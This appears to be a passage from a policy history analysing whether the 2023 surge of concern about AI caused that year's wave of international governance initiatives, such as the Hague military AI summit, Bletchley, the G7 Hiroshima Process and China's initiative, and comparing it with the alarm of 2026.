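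Testing the first premise requires counting initiatives, and the count depends heavily on which documents qualify. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) collects 13 formal AI policies that major supranational bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025. Eight are from the European Union and none are from the G7 or the AI summits, so a count based on this collection would miss both the G7's code and the Bletchley declaration.

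The table below counts a text, body or summit if AI is its whole subject, governments or an intergovernmental organisation launched it, and it involves states from more than one continent. Each initiative counts once, in the year of its first public result, so revisions and later meetings are not counted. Texts from a single process count as one initiative. The candidates come from Natorski's survey, plus the G20's principles, the UN Advisory Body and the international network of AI safety institutes. The rule excludes the talks on autonomous weapons, which governments have held at the UN as a separate subject since 2014.

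| Year | Initiatives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None (G7 ministers discussed AI among other subjects) | 0 |
| 2017 | None (G7 ministers discussed AI among other subjects) | 0 |
| 2018 | G7 ministers' and leaders' statements on AI | 1 |
| 2019 | OECD principles; G20 principles | 2 |
| 2020 | Global Partnership on AI; AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led military group | 2 |
| 2021 | NATO's AI strategy; UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2 |
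| 2022 | None | 0 |
| 2023 | The Hague summit on military AI; US political declaration on military AI; G7 Hiroshima Process; China's Global AI Governance Initiative; UN Advisory Body; Bletchley summit | 6 |
| 2024 | UN General Assembly resolutions led by the United States, by China, and by the Netherlands and South Korea; Council of Europe treaty; network of AI safety institutes | 5 |

By this count, governments launched at least one initiative in four of the seven years before 2023, so the first premise is only roughly true. The gap in 2022 is slightly misleading, because the Council of Europe began negotiating its treaty that year and the Dutch government was preparing its summit. Including the regional texts in Natorski's survey would add one to 2023 (from Latin America and the Caribbean) and three to 2024 (from the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian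 Nations).

The UNESCO recommendation shows that most of the world's governments had already negotiated over AI, and disagreed about it, before the surge. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, asked a group of experts for a first draft, which governments then negotiated. All its member states adopted the text in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Its provisions include advice against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. According to Natorski, Russia and Iran consistently tried to obstruct the talks, and many governments wanted to keep AI rules in national hands. The United States, then outside UNESCO, took part only as an observer.

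Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) also observed, in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI was increasingly the subject of global regulatory initiatives. They wrote this in April 2023, before the G7 leaders, the UN or Britain had launched their 2023 initiatives. For the 2022 edition of ITU's yearly survey, 40 UN organisations reported 281 AI projects, 84 of them new.

### The summit in The Hague

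The first global AI summit of 2023 took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and dealt with military uses of AI. It resulted from a motion that the Dutch parliament had passed in April 2019.

In a letter of 8 July 2022, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers described their preparations for an international AI summit (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2022). They had decided to hold it in early 2023, chosen three main themes and begun talks with 17 countries about a political result. On 21 September, ten weeks before ChatGPT came out, the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the summit at the UN and gave its exact dates and venue (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*, 2022).

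About 2,000 people attended, and 57 states agreed on a joint call to action, according to GCSP (2023), a security policy centre in Geneva. Those states included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. The United States also presented its own political declaration on military AI there, which 47 states had endorsed by the end of the year.

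The Hague summit was under way before ChatGPT, in the sense used for the other initiatives. It shows that, without the surge, a government could plan a large international AI summit and get both the United States and China to support its conclusions. But the Dutch ministers gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one reason the subject was urgent, and they limited the summit to military operations. The summit is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would have called one on civilian AI without the surge.

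### Did 2023 stand out?

The second premise of the continuity argument, that the older causes were still at work, is probably true. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) connects the rapid growth of international AI institutions with AI's cross-border effects, which predate ChatGPT. But the older causes had produced an average of 1.4 initiatives a year from 2018 to 2022, and there were six in 2023.

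If initiatives arrived independently at that average rate, six or more would arrive in about one year in 300. The rate may have been rising because AI systems were improving, but even if it had doubled by 2023, that many would arrive in only about one year in 15. The year was less unusual than these odds suggest, because governments react to one another and their initiatives do not arrive independently.

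Of the six initiatives, only the Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley summit and China's initiative were newly launched. The Hague summit would have happened without the surge, and it gave the United States an occasion to present its military declaration. The UN Advisory Body had been proposed in 2020. The surge fully explains the year's unusual total only if it also explains the timing of the UN body, which it probably does.

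The rank of the people involved distinguishes 2023 less clearly, because national leaders had taken up AI before. The G7's leaders issued their own text on AI in 2018, and the G20's leaders supported principles on it in 2019. More leaders were involved within a single year in 2023, when the G7's leaders ordered the Hiroshima Process, Sunak called the Bletchley summit, and President Xi Jinping announced China's initiative.

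The 2023 initiatives differ most clearly from earlier ones in subject. Christodorescu and colleagues compared the general concerns in the Bletchley declaration, such as human rights, fairness, transparency and privacy, with those in earlier international agreements. All of them had already appeared in texts such as the OECD's, except manipulated or deceptive AI-generated content. The declaration was unusual because it treated frontier AI separately, including the danger that people might fail to understand or control it. The G7's code is unusual in a similar way, because it sets out what developers of the most advanced systems should test for.

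The third premise is therefore false with respect to subject matter. The continuity argument supports only the conclusion that, without the surge, governments would still have met in The Hague and the G7 would probably have done some low-profile work on making national rules compatible. Nothing in the record from 2016 to 2022 suggests that 28 countries were about to sign a text on catastrophic risk.

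### Creation: the launches followed the surge and cited it

The argument for crediting the surge also has three premises:

1. The launches of 2023 followed the surge closely.
2. The people who launched them gave it as a reason.
3. Nothing else that happened around that time explains the launches as well.

From these it follows that the surge probably caused them.

The first premise is true but proves little, because everything governments announced in 2023 followed ChatGPT, whatever its cause. The Hague summit shows how easily someone could mistake this order of events for evidence of a cause. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that the conference came at a time of record interest in AI, thanks to ChatGPT. Hoekstra began his opening speech with three sentences on AI's potential, its risks and the need for international guidelines, then revealed that ChatGPT had written them (Hoekstra,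 2023, *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*).

The letter of July 2022 shows that ChatGPT was not the cause of the summit, though a historian who had only the date, the news report and the speech might well conclude that it was.

The same speech shows why the second premise is weak. Hoekstra cited ChatGPT to support an argument for speed, but he had already made that argument the previous September, when he said governments would regret it if they did not agree on military AI now.

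Proposals can also follow the surge and cite it without being carried out. In spring 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested an international agency for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres supported the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In September South Korea and the Holy See also called for an international AI organisation, and Spain offered to host one. Governments have not founded such an agency.

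Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions takes a crisis, and gives as examples the League of Nations after the First World War, the UN after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2023 there was alarm but no comparable disaster. On this view, the surge could produce declarations, panels and voluntary codes, which require little of governments, but not an agency with inspectors.

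The third premise is the hardest to defend for the wave as a whole, because AI systems were improving, the EU was finishing its law, the war in Ukraine had changed security policy, and the leaders of Japan and Britain each wanted a success abroad. The premise is easier to defend for particular initiatives, where there is evidence beyond dates and speeches. The UN proposal had stalled for two years before it advanced, the G7 copied American wording that companies had agreed to after the warnings, and the British government's policy changed between March and June 2023. The creation argument works only when evidence of this kind supports it.

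### AI in the General Assembly

The rise in mentions of AI at the UN General Assembly's general debate, where national leaders speak in turn every September, seems to support the creation argument directly. AI featured in 39 of the 2023 speeches, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023), which describes this as a sharp rise on 2022 and credits it mainly to ChatGPT. Natorski compares the 39 speeches with only two mentions in 2017.

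The two figures may have been counted differently. In his 2023 speech, reproduced in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, Guterres recalled that when he brought up AI in 2017, "only two other leaders even uttered the term". If the 2017 figure comes from that remark, it excludes Guterres himself and relies on his memory or a search by his staff, while Digital Watch used both software and human experts.

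Even perfect counts for 2017 and 2023 could not isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because they are six years apart. If mentions rose by the same amount each year, there would have been about 33 in September 2022 and only six more a year later. If mentions instead stayed near two until 2022, almost the whole increase came after ChatGPT.

Digital Watch does have a yearly series for speeches on digital issues in general. Digital Watch (2023) gives the number of speakers as follows:

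| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 63 | 84 | 76 | 83 | 92 | 94 |

Comparing only the endpoints of these figures can be misleading. The number of speakers who took up digital issues doubled over the period, but nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT, and there were only two more in 2023 than in 2022.

But much of the increase in mentions of AI probably did come in the last year, when leaders who already talked about technology switched to AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022), a long summary of the 2022 debate, reports only the Philippines, on weapons, and Rwanda, on peacebuilding, as mentioning AI by name. Though the summary isn't a count and other speakers may have mentioned AI in passing, Digital Watch would hardly have written so little about it if anything like 33 speakers had brought it up.

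That still would not show that the surge caused the initiatives. When the debate took place in late September 2023, the G7 process was four months old and Britain had announced its summit. Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) reports that Japan and Britain drew attention to the Hiroshima Process, and that Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia supported the planned UN Advisory Body. Some of the 39 speeches mentioned AI because governments had already launched initiatives.

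### Displacement: attention to extreme risk cost something

The displacement argument differs from the other two because it concerns work that the surge may have held back:

1. Before ChatGPT, governments and international organisations were working to protect people from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI was already causing.
2. Attention to extreme risk drew time, money and political interest away from this work.
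3. As a result, the work achieved less than it would have done.

If this is right, the surge caused some things and prevented others, and a list of new initiatives leaves out what it prevented.

The critics made this case most prominently just before the Bletchley summit. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while including a few large companies. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, for example when an algorithm dismissed someone from a job or marked them down for a loan because of their identity or postcode.

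The first premise is true. UNESCO had adopted its recommendation, the Council of Europe was negotiating a human rights treaty, and in October 2022 the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary guidelines on fairness and accountability.

Some evidence for the second premise comes from Washington. Christodorescu and colleagues report that the rise of generative AI shifted policymakers' attention from harms in the use of AI to the risks of what the models could do. Bletchley fits the same pattern, since both of its practical results, the testing agreement and the scientific report, concerned the most capable models.

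However, the total amount of political attention can grow. In the year after ChatGPT's release, members of the US Congress held more than a dozen hearings on AI and introduced over 50 AI-related bills, so a subject could have received a smaller share of attention but more in total. At the General Assembly in 2023, extreme risk did not crowd out other subjects. Digital Watch lists only four countries under existential threat (Britain, Israel, Malta, and St Vincent and the Grenadines), and far more that spoke about unequal access, weapons or the need for common rules.

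The drop in speeches on human rights is weaker evidence against the surge than it first appears. Digital Watch's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly’s 74th session* (2019) lists eleven speeches on digital technology and human rights in 2019, and Digital Watch counted six in 2023. Over the same period, speeches on cybersecurity stayed at 23 and those on digital development rose from 41 to 44. But in 2019 Digital Watch already described interest in rights as declining, and it may have sorted the speeches differently in the two years.

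The third premise has the least support. In 2024, the Council of Europe finished its treaty, the EU passed its AI Act, and the OECD added new protections to its principles. These efforts may still have lost something, but the treaty's weaker terms for private companies came mainly from bargaining between governments, not from the surge. In the United States, Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the lack of action on conventional algorithmic harms to gridlock in Congress, and that gridlock existed before ChatGPT.

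The surge may have helped the older work a little by giving people a reason to cite it. In a UN speech reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, the speaker named the UNESCO recommendation and the 2018–2019 principles on autonomous weapons as existing "entry points" for governing AI.

The surge therefore probably drew attention away from other subjects in Britain and the United States, and critics were right that the guests at Bletchley represented some interests much better than others. But no rights-based international process is known to have stopped or been delayed because of the surge. The critics' case would be stronger with evidence that governments moved officials from other subjects to AI risk, or withdrew money from an existing programme.

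### Initiatives that prompted other initiatives

Governments also acted because other governments had. Such influences are missing from all three arguments, which cover only the surge's effect on each government separately. For example, the OECD's new provision on stopping a dangerous system came partly from the discussions at Bletchley, and the UN worried about losing ground to the G7 and Britain.

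China's Global AI Governance Initiative may be the clearest example. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Under its principles, countries supplying AI to others should respect the recipients' sovereignty and laws, and all countries should have equal rights to develop and govern the technology. Natorski reports that observers saw it as a response to Western-led initiatives and an attempt to organise the Global South. About 40 states have taken part in its workshops.

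The timing and content support this reading. The announcement came two weeks before the Bletchley summit, while the G7 was finishing its code, and an appeal for equality among states makes sense as a criticism of a group of only seven. But China also needed something to announce at its own forum, and it had regulated AI at home since 2021. It attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration, so it was competing with the Western initiatives without boycotting them.

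The rivalry continued in 2024. The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and both passed by consensus, as the UK government's *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* notes. Each country then co-led a group of friendly states, the United States with Morocco and China with Zambia. Two of the five initiatives counted for 2024 may therefore have come as much from competition as from concern about AI.

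A hypothetical example shows how such reactions affect the calculation of credit. Suppose the surge raises the chance of a Western summit from 10% to 90%. A rival government pays no attention to the surge, but has a 60% chance of launching its own initiative if the summit takes place and a 10% chance if it does not. The chance of the rival initiative is then 55% with the surge and 15% without it. The formula for the probability of necessity gives the surge about 73% of the credit for the rival initiative, even though its founders never thought about AI risk, and gives the summit about 83%.

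The two shares add up to far more than 100% because they overlap, as the surge had most of its influence through the summit. Adding them would be a mistake, and so would subtracting the summit's share and crediting the surge only with what is left.

Six initiatives in one year are also weaker evidence that the surge mattered than six independent ones would be, because one or two may have set off the others. If Sunak had decided against a summit, the UN might have launched its body later, the G7 might have taken until December to finish its code, and China might have saved its announcement for another occasion. The wave would then have looked much smaller, even with the same level of public alarm.

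### The alarm of 2026

Concern about AI rose again in 2026, providing a second case to compare with 2023. Chesterman notes that by the middle of that year, there were signs that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model were changing the prospects for international red lines on uncontrollable AI.

This time, governments had many more places to take their concerns. In November 2022 the main options were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO and an unfinished treaty. By the autumn of 2026 there were also the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes and the G7's reporting framework. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and by June 2026 *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026)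 had described it as an emerging institution. The UN panel and dialogue and the Chinese organisation all predated the alarm of that autumn, so it cannot have created them, though it could still change their pace or their tasks.

The G20's principles of September 2026 hardly read as a response to alarm about AI risk. Their preference for rules about demonstrated harms matches the position the United States already held when Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025. The United States held the G20 presidency and led the work on the principles. In 2023, by contrast, the hosts, Japan and Britain, wanted to act on advanced AI. The comparison suggests that alarm has much less effect on international texts when the government setting the agenda does not share it.

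It is too early to judge what else the alarm of autumn 2026 will produce. Eleven months passed between ChatGPT's release and the announcements of late October 2023, and the G7 took five months to turn its leaders' instruction into a code. At a similar pace, the first results would come in spring 2027 or later. Because so many institutions already exist, those results are more likely to be new tasks for existing bodies than new bodies. They will also be harder to attribute than Bletchley was, because each of those bodies would have produced something in 2027 anyway.
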